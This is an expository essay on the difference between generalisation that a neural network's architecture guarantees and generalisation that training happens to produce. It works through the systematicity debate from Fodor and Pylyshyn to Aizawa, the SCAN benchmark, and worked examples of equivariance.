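# Architecturally required and incidental generalisation in neural networks

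## Architecture, weights and inputs unlike the training data

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a translation, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers specify the form of those steps, and a training procedure sets the numbers in them from examples. A network generalises when it performs correctly on inputs outside those examples. Engineers usually test this on new inputs of the same kind, but a network in use also receives inputs of other kinds, and it may handle them correctly for quite different reasons.

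Suppose two networks sort photographs of hammers from photographs of wrenches. The tool is upright in every training photograph, and each network correctly labels 98% of a new batch of upright photographs and 98% of the same batch turned on its side. One of them, the four-way network, handles the turned photographs equally well by design. It passes every photograph through the same layers four times, once in each quarter-turn orientation, and averages the four results. Turning the photograph by ninety degrees only changes the order of the four copies, so the average stays the same whatever weights training produces. The other, the plain network, handles them equally well because training happened to produce weights that respond to the shape of a hammer's head in any orientation.

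The four-way network will give a sideways photograph the same label as the upright one, even when that label is wrong. This follows from its design, so it can be predicted before training and would still hold if the network were retrained on other photographs. The design does not determine how the network will label a hammer that is tilted by thirty degrees or half hidden in a toolbox. The plain network's ability to handle sideways photographs is known only from trials. That network may cope with tilted hammers too, or it may fail on the next sideways photograph, and a second network trained in the same way might lack the ability altogether.

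*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between accuracy and exactness. A fitted network can be highly accurate on all the inputs where it has been tested and still only approximate the rule behind the data, and the difference shows on other inputs. The paper adds that built-in structure gives exactness only where a person supplied the right structure. It argues more broadly that a model generalises beyond its training data only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The plain network is some evidence against that thesis, since a useful score on sideways photographs does not require exactness.

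### One design, many functions

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture is the fixed design, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which parts share weights. The architecture defines a family of functions from inputs to outputs, and setting the weights selects one of them. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares the weights to knobs. Its example is a program that listens for the word "Alexa"; a different setting of the knobs would probably give a program in the same family that responds only to "Apricot". A network stores everything it keeps from training in its weights, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) calls its "only form of memory".

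A family can also lack the right function. Many common networks can compute only straight pieces joined at corners, and beyond the last corner their output continues in a straight line, so no setting of the weights makes them follow *x*² indefinitely. They can come close within the range of the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of ten units on samples of *x*² for *x* between −1 and 4 and found errors of up to 0.27 in that range, with zero error only at isolated points.

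Training picks one function from the family. It normally starts from random weights, computes outputs for some of the examples and measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, moves the weight in that direction, and repeats the process. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights. The starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random, and the seed is the number that fixes these choices. The resulting function therefore depends on the architecture, the data, the optimiser and the seed.

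The influence of the seed can last. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models under different seeds and measured how much their predicted probabilities differed for each token (a word or a piece of one). The models' predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never fully reconverged. Predictions converged sooner on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if the seed matters most where data are scarce.

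### Why the data leave a choice

A small calculation shows how several functions can fit the same examples perfectly. Let the training data be the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and let the family be all cubic polynomials. Every function of the form

*f*(*x*) = *x* + *c* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

passes through all three points, because the added term is zero at each of them. At *x* = 3 the function equals 3 + 6*c*. So *c* = 0 gives 3, *c* = 1 gives 9 and *c* = −1 gives −3, all with zero training error. A fourth training point would settle *c*, but polynomials of one degree more would bring the freedom back. In a family of straight lines, any two of the points would have fixed the answer at 3. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a case of this sort to explain the behaviour of large networks, which usually have far more weights than a cubic has coefficients.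 Their inputs are also far larger. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, and no collection of photographs covers more than a sliver of the possible ones.

Testing on held-out data does not remove the difficulty if those data come from the same source as the training set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem precisely. Let *F* be the family of functions and *F*\* the members of *F* that score nearly best on data from the training distribution. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of *F*\*. If these behave differently on other inputs, the pipeline may return one that fails on those inputs even though *F*\* contains one that succeeds, because the score does not distinguish them. Similarly, a system of linear equations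 with more unknowns than independent equations has a whole line or plane of solutions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong rule. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. Ink predicts the label in such data, so one would expect every well-trained network to use it. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, changing only the random seed may change what the network does on unfamiliar inputs.

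Many functions can fit the same data, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them over others, whether or not it excludes the others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who proved in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot do better than memorise. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, including deep networks and the methods proposed in theories of universal induction, which are meant to make predictions in every subject.

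*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard biases, which restrict the family of functions through the architecture, from soft biases, which keep the whole family but steer training towards its simpler members. Wilson's standard example of a hard bias is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. His example of a soft bias is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty added to the loss that is larger for higher powers of *x*. If the data points lie along a line, training then tends to produce a straight line, but it can still use the higher powers if they are needed to fit more data. He favours soft biases because real data may obey a constraint only approximately, in which case a hard bias would exclude the true function. However, a soft bias also leaves the badly behaved functions in the family.

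### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the term for whole datasets. Test data are out of distribution when the joint distribution of inputs *X* and correct outputs *Y* differs between training and testing. The relevant case here is covariate shift, in which P(*X*) changes but P(*Y*|*X*), the correct output for a given input, does not. For example, a hammer should still be classified as a hammer when it is turned sideways. If P(*Y*|*X*) changed, a network that had learned the old rule perfectly would give wrong answers.

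An input may be unfamiliar because it combines known parts in a new way. Systematic generalisation is the correct handling of such inputs, according to the rule that governs the old combinations. A learner that understands "John loves Mary" and, without further training, "Mary loves John" has generalised systematically. Accepting the new sentence is not enough, because a program that ignores word order will accept it and mistake who loves whom. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* uses the same pair of sentences to present the core of a long philosophical dispute, which began over whether networks can explain why people who can understand one sentence can also understand the other.

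New combinations differ in difficulty. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, discuss a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity is the ability to process new sentences in which every word is in a position it held in training. A model trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to process "Mary loves John", because it has already seen "Mary" as the subject and "John" as the object. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity is the ability to process a word in a position it never held in training, such as "Mary" as the subject when it had appeared only as the object.

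A transformed input is a known input changed as a whole by a single operation, such as a rotation, a shift or a mirror reflection. The sideways photographs are an example. The correct output depends on the task. The label "hammer" should stay the same when the picture is rotated, but if the task is to report which way the handle points, the answer should rotate by the same angle.

Finally, an input may be longer than any in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) calls the ability to handle such inputs productivity, though the more recent name is length generalisation. The paper tests it separately from systematicity, which is the ability to handle "brown cat" after learning "brown dog" and "black cat". The two overlap, because a longer sentence also combines its parts in new ways. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no length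 generalisation, because a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a new position.

### The SCAN task

Much of the experimental work on systematic generalisation uses SCAN, an artificial language of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The network receives a command in simplified English and must produce the matching sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Around" means doing the action at each step of a full turn, so "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. "After" reverses the order of the two parts it joins. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct translation.

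With so small a language, an experimenter can control exactly what is new at test time. Lake and Baroni divided the commands in three main ways:

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The remaining 20% | The command as a whole; its parts occur elsewhere in training |
| New verb | "Jump" alone, and all commands built from the other verbs | All composed commands with "jump" | "Jump" together with any other word |
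| Longer outputs | The 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | The 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | The length of the action sequence |

The new-verb split repeats the bare command "jump" until it makes up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the networks have ample exposure to the word. Another version uses "turn left" as the isolated command. This is a milder test, because the action LTURN still appears throughout training in commands such as "walk left". In the length split, the outputs grow much more than the commands do. No command exceeds nine words, but the four-word command "jump around left thrice" already requires 24 actions.

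Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. They place the length split at quasi-systematicity or above, and think the new-verb split aims at strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. The training commands in the new-verb split also don't determine which function the network learns. For example, a function that translates "jump twice" as a single JUMP fits all of them. Lake and Baroni allow that a model may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, though they suspect people would have no trouble with the task.

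### Required and incidental generalisation

Generalisation is *architecturally required* when any setting of the weights that gives correct outputs on a stated set of seen inputs must also give correct outputs on a stated set of unseen inputs. It is *incidental*, or *emergent*, when a trained network gives correct outputs on unseen inputs even though its architecture also allows weights that fit the training data but fail on those inputs.

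*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) defines a notion close to required generalisation. Under its definition, a model generalises compositionally if being right on one set of texts ensures that it is right on the set's compositional closure, which is all the texts that can be built from the same parts and rules. Required generalisation adds the condition "for every setting of the weights", so the architecture alone must ensure that being right on the set means being right on its closure.

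Built-in structure does not always guarantee generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues describe recursive networks as "compositional by design", because the modeller supplies a sentence's grammatical tree and the network combines the words in the order of the tree. Training still has to find the function that combines them, and that function may be right for "brown dog" and "black cat" but wrong for "brown cat". Duneau compared quantum-circuit models with neural ones. Both had the grammar built in, so the grammar cannot account for the difference of at least 10% between their scores on systematicity.

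Both definitions refer to particular sets of inputs, so one network can show both kinds of generalisation. If the four-way network also recognises a hammer tilted by thirty degrees, that success is incidental. Incidental success need not be luck, since training might produce it with every seed. The test scores in the hammer example were identical, so telling the two kinds apart requires inspecting the design.

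Required and incidental generalisation differ in what they let one predict about inputs that nobody has tried. The four-way network's answer to a sideways photograph follows from its design, whereas the evidence for a soft bias comes from the runs and inputs that someone has examined. This would hold even if the bias were so strong that no training run ever ended at the failing weights, although the difference in kind might then seem to matter little in practice.

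## The demand that systematicity be necessary

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it crucial whether a network's design requires it to give the right answers. They were writing about the human mind. As classicists, they modelled it as a computer that stores symbols and rearranges them. Their opponents, the connectionists, model it as a neural network whose knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone could build a network that behaves as people do. They objected that nothing about being a network would make it behave that way, so the theory that the mind is a network leaves the behaviour unexplained.

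### The argument of 1988

The argument runs in five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is a law about minds and no accident.
3. A theory of the mind's architecture must therefore explain it.
4. Classical symbol systems explain it.
5. Connectionist networks do not, unless they implement a classical system.

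Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for systematicity starts with language. Someone who learns a language from an enormous phrase book can learn any part of it without the rest. He might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never know their language this way, except for its vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence means having the thought it expresses. They could have argued instead from people's ability to understand sentences of any length, but connectionists denied that this ability is unlimited, and the argument from systematicity doesn't require it to be.

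Classicists explain the pattern by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. "John loves the girl" consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and so does "the girl loves John". If the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, and the parts keep roughly the same meaning in each, then a mind that can think one can also think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the problem with a network that has one unit for the premise "P and Q and R", another for "P and Q", and a connection from each to a unit for the conclusion P. The two premise units have no parts in common, even though their labels suggest that the premises are related, so an engineer can include one connection and leave out the other. Networks could therefore model a mind that draws the conclusion from premises with one, three or five components but never from premises with two, four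 or six. The architecture is "utterly indifferent" among such possibilities, but real minds do not have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a connectionist who promised to build only networks without these gaps would then have to explain the mechanism by which nature produces only networks of that sort.

The exception in the fifth step depends on what Fodor and Pylyshyn mean by an architecture. They mean the basic operations and resources that a "user's manual" would describe, so far as these operate on representations. The parts underneath may be organised quite differently, just as a laptop's transistors are organised differently from the spreadsheet that runs on them. So they did not object to the idea that neurons form a connectionist network on which a symbol system runs.

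### Whether thought is systematic by law

The claim is that the laws of nature rule out minds with gaps in their systematicity, just as they rule out copper that does not conduct electricity. Philosophers call this nomological or nomic necessity. It is weaker than logical necessity, and nobody in the dispute holds that such a mind would be self-contradictory.

Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, adapts a definition of systematicity by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. In Hadley's version, an agent is systematic if its architecture causally ensures that it can think or understand *aRb* (*a* stands in relation *R* to *b*) if and only if it can think or understand *bRa*. McLaughlin also included belief, but Hadley leaves it out because someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may well be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim, though she can understand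 the words and imagine a cartoon of it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by the psychologist Steven Pinker as evidence that children never go through a stage in which they treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. Hadley, however, cites the linguist David Ingram for substantial evidence that children lack the stronger forms of systematicity when they start to learn a language. According to Hadley, Ingram also thinks children pass through stages much like those on Hadley's own scale. If that is right, people acquire at least some of their systematicity.

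In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson doubts that language and thought are systematic in the way the argument claims. English has exceptions to any simple rule of swapping words of the same kind. One can give a library a book, but "donate a library a book" is hardly English. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss idioms, which they regard as exceptions that prove the rule: knowing the words in "the man kicked the bucket" does not tell anyone that the man died. Such cases are evidence against a law about sentences. They are weaker evidence against a law about thoughts, since a speaker who rejects "donate a library a book" can still think of the gift. However, the argument draws most of its evidence about thought from language. For animals without language, Fodor and Pylyshyn offer no data, but they bet that it is uncommon for an animal to be able to learn to pick the picture with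 the square larger than the triangle but not the reverse. They allow for exceptions, such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise only as a whole.

In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) replies to critics of this premise by restating the notion of systematicity, and maintains that connectionists still have to meet the challenge. The restatement cannot settle what children do. If the law holds only for adults, or only for the most part, a theory has to explain why gaps in systematicity are rare in adults. A strong tendency in learning could explain that as well as an architecture that rules out gaps could.

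### Binding a word to its role

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the case against networks contains no step that exempts networks running a classical system. If it were sound, it would show that these networks cannot combine meanings either, yet everyone agrees that they can. He traces the error to the use of example networks in which each concept has its own unit, and to the assumption that spreading a concept over many units makes no difference. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the argument fails but holds that the networks connectionists offered as counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

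If a network has one unit per word, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three units, so the network cannot tell the sentences apart. One remedy is to have a unit for each word in each role, such as "John as subject" and "John as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these two units are no more closely related to each other than either is to a unit for having a handle. What the network learns about John as subject therefore does not carry over to John as object.

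*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a general method that avoids both faults. Each word (the filler) and each role is a vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and assigns each product to its own unit. To store several bindings at once, it adds them unit by unit.

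For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). This example omits the verb, which would need a third role and longer vectors.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as object | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| By the same steps: "Mary loves John" | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

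The two sentences now have different codes, whereas adding the fillers alone would give (4, 3) for both. The subject and object can also be recovered from the code. Half the sum of units 1 and 2 gives the subject's first number, and half the sum of units 3 and 4 gives its second. For "John loves Mary" these are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. Subtracting the second unit in each pair from the first, then halving, gives the object: (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is Mary. Recovery is exact here because the role vectors are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0). The same calculations work for any filler, including a word that has never been a subject before.

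### Possible wirings and necessary ones

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with two objections. The first concerns the parts of a representation. They stipulated, in a passage Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the other is. John's vector, (1, 2), does not appear in the code 4, −2, 3, 1. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an absent part cannot cause anything, so no process could be sensitive to it.

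Chalmers ran an experiment that bears on this demand. He made 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each position, and their passive counterparts. One network learned to compress each of the 250 sentences into a pattern over 13 units and to unpack it again. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive without unpacking the words. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs unpacked to the correct passive, and the reverse task went equally well.

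That is good evidence that a network can use structure without first extracting the parts, but it is a weaker test of generalisation. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. With 75 of the 125 sentences in training, almost any random selection will include every word in every position, so the task requires at most weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. Chalmers notes that people can learn the passive without encountering more than half of the possible sentences.

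Aydede instead counts such a network as classical if it really has representations with combinable parts, and processes that respond to how the parts combine, however it stores the parts. Others, such as the philosopher Tim van Gelder, hold that how the parts are stored is exactly what separates the two camps. On Aydede's reading, the fifth step of the 1988 argument is easier to defend but is a much weaker claim, because a network that succeeds in this way falls under the exception.

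Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection grants that the network works. In a passage that both Hadley and Chalmers quote, they allow that Smolensky could wire a network so that it supports the vector for *aRb* if and only if it supports the one for *bRa*. But he could equally pair *aRb* with some unrelated *zSq*, or with *The Last of the Mohicans*. The architecture is "absolutely indifferent" among these options. In the numerical example, the four units can hold the code for either sentence, but whatever reads those units has its own weights, which could be set so that it responds correctly to 4, −2, 3, 1 and produces nonsense for 4, 2, 3, −1. Fodor and McLaughlin insisted that the challenge was to explain how systematicity could be necessary, not to show that systematic networks are possible.

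Chalmers calls this demand a red herring. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. In his view, the important question is whether a system would still have become systematic if it had developed in different surroundings. He therefore asks connectionists to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and to explain how a network would develop that property from any reasonable starting point. He thinks they have identified such a property but have not explained how it develops, because so little is known about how minds develop.

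This reply moves the necessity from the network to the process that produces it. That is fair, since a law about minds need only concern the minds that actually develop. But a single trained network does not show that the process must produce systematicity. Chalmers offers no proof that every setting of the weights that fits his 75 pairs would also get the other 50 right, or that training always leads to a setting that does. His opponents were not persuaded. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major classicist was known to have conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge, and in 1997 Fodor was still rejecting Smolensky's solution, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

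### What symbols need besides symbols

The fourth step, that classical systems do explain systematicity, received little scrutiny at first. Fodor and McLaughlin defend it briefly, arguing that a classical system cannot represent *aRb* without having *a*, *R* and *b* present as parts, and that a system with those parts already meets the conditions for representing *bRa*.

Hadley argues that having the parts of one thought does not guarantee the ability to form another from them. A classical system with symbols for "John", "loves" and "Mary" also needs algorithms to recombine them. In a 1994 essay that Hadley quotes, Smolensky made the harsher charge that systematicity is part of the definition of a symbol system, so classicists get it by assuming it. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because classicists do refer to structure-sensitive operations. Programs that parse or generate sentences give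 a reasonable idea of what these operations might be, even if such programs had covered only small languages at the time.

But Hadley argues that if the classicist may assume suitable algorithms, the connectionist may assume suitable weights. Evolution could have produced either. Once either is in place, the representations and the machinery together cause systematic behaviour by natural law in the same sense. The rules for building formulas in logic are elegant, but that is no evidence that natural law forces brains to use them.

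He answers the point about absent parts in a similar way. The vectors for the words determine the mathematical properties of the sentence's vector, and those properties determine what the network does with it. The words therefore have effects, because an indirect cause is still a cause. A classical symbol often acts no more directly, since an algorithm may have to analyse the whole expression before any one part can make a difference.

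Hadley's comparison is convincing for finished systems. A program with the right rules and a network with the right weights are equally bound to behave systematically. But an unsystematic network is just as bound by its weights to be unsystematic, so this kind of necessity cannot distinguish a good explanation of systematicity from a bad one.

### A standard that neither theory meets

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation and used it against classicism too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts his main example. A Turing machine, an abstract computer that writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions, has the symbols "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane"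 and "Mary loves Jane", but never the same sentences with the names reversed. A rule that the names must follow the order John, Mary, Jane would have this effect. The machine is still classical, because each sentence consists of parts and its meaning depends on their meanings and arrangement. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

A small grammar illustrates the same point. Phillips (2007), reviewing Aizawa's book in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, illustrates the classical explanation with three rules: a sentence is a subject, "loves" and an object; a subject is John or Mary; an object is John or Mary. These rules produce both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But if the second rule allows only John and the third only Mary, the grammar is just as classical but produces only the first sentence.

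Making a grammar recursive does not make systematicity necessary. A recursive grammar has a rule that can apply to its own output, as when "not" turns any sentence into a longer one. A system with such a rule can represent the denial of whatever it can represent, but it may still be unable to swap John and Mary in a sentence. Aizawa also argued that for any finite set of sentences, one can write a recursive grammar that generates some of them and not others.

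The classicist can add the assumption that human minds have only grammars that produce systematicity, and the connectionist can add the same assumption about networks. Phillips illustrates the connectionist's case with an imaginary rule that networks with an even number of units are systematic and those with an odd number are not. Assuming that every brain has an even number makes the theory fit the facts, but the only basis for that assumption is the facts it was meant to explain.

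Aizawa compared such additions with one in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels along a large circle around the Earth. Nothing in that system keeps Mercury and Venus near the Sun, so Ptolemy added the assumption that the centres of their small circles stay in line with it. This assumption gives the right answer, but Copernicus's system doesn't need it, because both planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and so must appear near the Sun from the Earth. Aizawa concluded that, by this standard, neither classicism nor connectionism explains systematicity.

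Hadley (1997) replies in *Explaining Systematicity* that many accepted scientific explanations could not meet the standard either, and Phillips has a related doubt. Aizawa takes his standard from the history of astronomy and biology, but he warns that philosophers cannot say in general what makes a standard appropriate. He also lists other kinds of explanation, including explanation by substructure, such as an explanation of why water freezes. An account of how trained weights produce systematic behaviour might be of this kind, and it would be odd to reject it because other weights would have produced different behaviour.

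Relaxing the standard does not restore the 1988 argument. If a grammar plus the claim that minds have the right grammar is a good enough explanation, then a network plus the claim that training finds the right weights may be one too. The classicist can still say that his theory needs fewer extra assumptions. A grammar with one category for noun phrases is simpler than one with separate lists for subjects and objects, and Fodor and Pylyshyn write that a classical theory would have to go out of its way to allow for gaps. But this is only a soft bias, since it favours simple grammars while leaving the others possible. Experiments can test whether network training has a comparable bias.

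### Prompting and feedback as auxiliary hypotheses

Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's analysis to present-day AI. Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each word by drawing on the words around it. Eponon and colleagues grant that this combines parts, but deny that it guarantees systematic recombination. Developers use other methods to make up for the lack. In chain-of-thought prompting, they get the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes it favour the kind they prefer. Eponon and colleagues class both as auxiliary hypotheses of the Ptolemaic sort, since both methods produce behaviour that the underlying theory leaves open.

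The paper then concludes that current systems fail to recombine what they know because of an architectural constraint, which neither scale nor gradual engineering will remove. Its evidence includes a study in which models specialised for mathematics solved competition problems but failed when they had to chain two elementary problems. It also cites networks' poor results on new combinations in SCAN and the lasting difficulty of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

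The conclusion does not follow from Aizawa's argument. Ptolemy's addition was unsatisfactory as an explanation, but it correctly predicted the observed positions of Mercury and Venus. Likewise, knowing that an architecture permits both systematic and unsystematic weights is not enough to predict which kind training will produce, or how often. The trained network could fail on every new combination or succeed on all of them. The analogy is also loose because a theorist adds an auxiliary hypothesis to make a theory fit, whereas feedback training changes the weights of an actual system, and written intermediate steps change the input from which it computes its answer. Either may cause the system to behave systematically, whether or not it helps explain why.

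So the claim about performance has to rest on the record of failures, and such records become outdated quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for the language model Claude Opus 5 on the first version of ARC-AGI (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). High scores count against the view that the architecture makes these puzzles lastingly difficult, but they do not answer the point about explanation. That point supports a more modest worry, that someone who knows only that a model is a transformer has no assurance that it will handle a combination nobody has tried.

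Eponon and colleagues propose their own remedy, a conceptual framework called ReSynth, which keeps reasoning, purpose and memory in separate modules. The reasoning module has two operations. Decomposition extracts the constraints that govern an observed structure, and recomposition generates every arrangement that satisfies a chosen set of constraints. The output of each operation is always a valid input to the other, a property they call closure. They infer that a system that can analyse a structure can also generate all its permissible variants, and that systematicity therefore follows from the design.

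Much of this follows from the definition of recomposition, and Smolensky accused classicists of making the same move. The result also depends on extracting the right constraints. Suppose that decomposition sees only the three sentences that Aizawa's machine can write, and extracts the constraint that names come in the order John, Mary, Jane. Recomposition under that constraint will never produce "Mary loves John", even though the operations are closed. Dropping the constraint would allow that sentence, but dropping the constraint on word order as well would allow "Mary John loves", and closure does not determine which constraints to drop. The design therefore guarantees that the module can use whatever constraints it has found, but leaves open which it finds among those that fit the same examples, just as the design of an ordinary network leaves open which weights it learns.

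### How much belongs to the architecture

These disagreements depend on a decision about what to hold fixed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's user's manual does not settle it, because a single machine can have several manuals. Aydede gives the example of a program written in Pascal, which runs through a lower-level language, which in turn runs on a particular computer's machine code. Each level has its own basic operations. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, is usually not a classical system at its own lowest level, but it can run one.

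A network can also be described at several levels of detail. The least detailed description mentions only units and weighted connections. At that level the charge of indifference is correct, because the description covers every network that anyone could build. The four-way network that classifies hammers and wrenches fits this description too, but its layout ensures that a hammer on its side gets the same label as an upright one, whatever the weights. Fodor and McLaughlin conflate the layout with the weights when they discuss how Smolensky might "wire" a network.

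Hadley's comparison with algorithms suggests describing a network in full, including its trained weights. Under that description, every network necessarily does whatever it does, including making mistakes, so the idea of a generalisation that the architecture requires is no longer useful. Holding the layout fixed while the weights vary avoids both extremes and lets one prove or refute indifference for a particular design. It still leaves out the training procedure, where Chalmers expected to find the necessity.

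## Generalisation guaranteed by the architecture

To prove that a design is not indifferent, one has to rule out every setting of the weights that fits the seen examples and fails on the unseen ones. Write *f*(*x*; *w*) for the output of a network with weights *w* on the input *x*, and *t*(*x*) for the correct output. In these terms, the definition of required generalisation from a seen set *S* to an unseen set *S*′ is that, for every *w*,

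if *f*(*x*; *w*) = *t*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f*(*x*′; *w*) = *t*(*x*′) for all *x*′ in *S*′.

A single setting of the weights that fits *S* but fails somewhere on *S*′ refutes such a claim, while no number of successful training runs can prove it. The condition holds trivially if no weights fit *S*, so a guarantee is useful only when the network can fit the seen examples. For example, a family of straight lines gives a useful guarantee whenever the target is a line. For neural networks, the clearest guarantees come from symmetry.

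### Equivariance and orbits

A group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one transformation in the set, and the set also contains the inverse of each transformation. For example, rotations of a photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The orbit of an input *x* is the set of all inputs *g*·*x*, where *g* is a transformation in the group, so the orbit of a photograph under these rotations is the photograph in its four orientations.

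A function *f* is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way:

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every *g* and *x*.

A function *f* is invariant to a transformation *g* if applying *g* to the input leaves the output unchanged, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*). In the hammer example, the label should be invariant and the handle's direction should be equivariant.

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, give a one-line proof that a correct output on one input then settles the whole orbit. If the network is right about *x*, and the correct outputs have the same symmetry as the network, then

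*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) = *g*·*t*(*x*) = *t*(*g*·*x*).

The first equality holds because the network is equivariant, the second because its output on *x* is correct, and the third because the task is also equivariant. An architecture that is equivariant for every setting of its weights therefore guarantees generalisation from *x* to the rest of *x*'s orbit, but only on tasks that share the symmetry.

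Engineers usually build the symmetry into each layer. If rotating any layer's input also rotates its output, then rotating the network's input rotates its final output. A single layer without this property can break the symmetry of the whole network.

### A ring of four positions

In one example, an input consists of four numbers arranged in a ring, and the task is to move every number one step clockwise. The only training pair maps (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). The group consists of the four rotations of the ring.

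A circular convolution uses the same four weights to compute the output at every position. The weight *k*₀ multiplies the input at that position, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ multiply the inputs one, two and three steps back around the ring. On the training input, the output is (*k*₀, *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃). This is correct only if *k*₁ is 1 and the other three weights are 0, so the training example determines all four weights. The network must then output (0, 0, 0, 1) on (0, 0, 1, 0), although the third input was always 0 in training.

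A free linear map has sixteen weights, one for each pair of an input position and an output position. Changing a weight affects the output only if the number at its input position is not zero. In the training input, only the first number is nonzero. Training therefore sets the four weights leading from the first position to their correct values, while the other twelve receive no gradient and keep their initial values. If the four weights leading from the third position started at 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the trained map turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4). The family contains the right function, but the training pair does not constrain those twelve weights.

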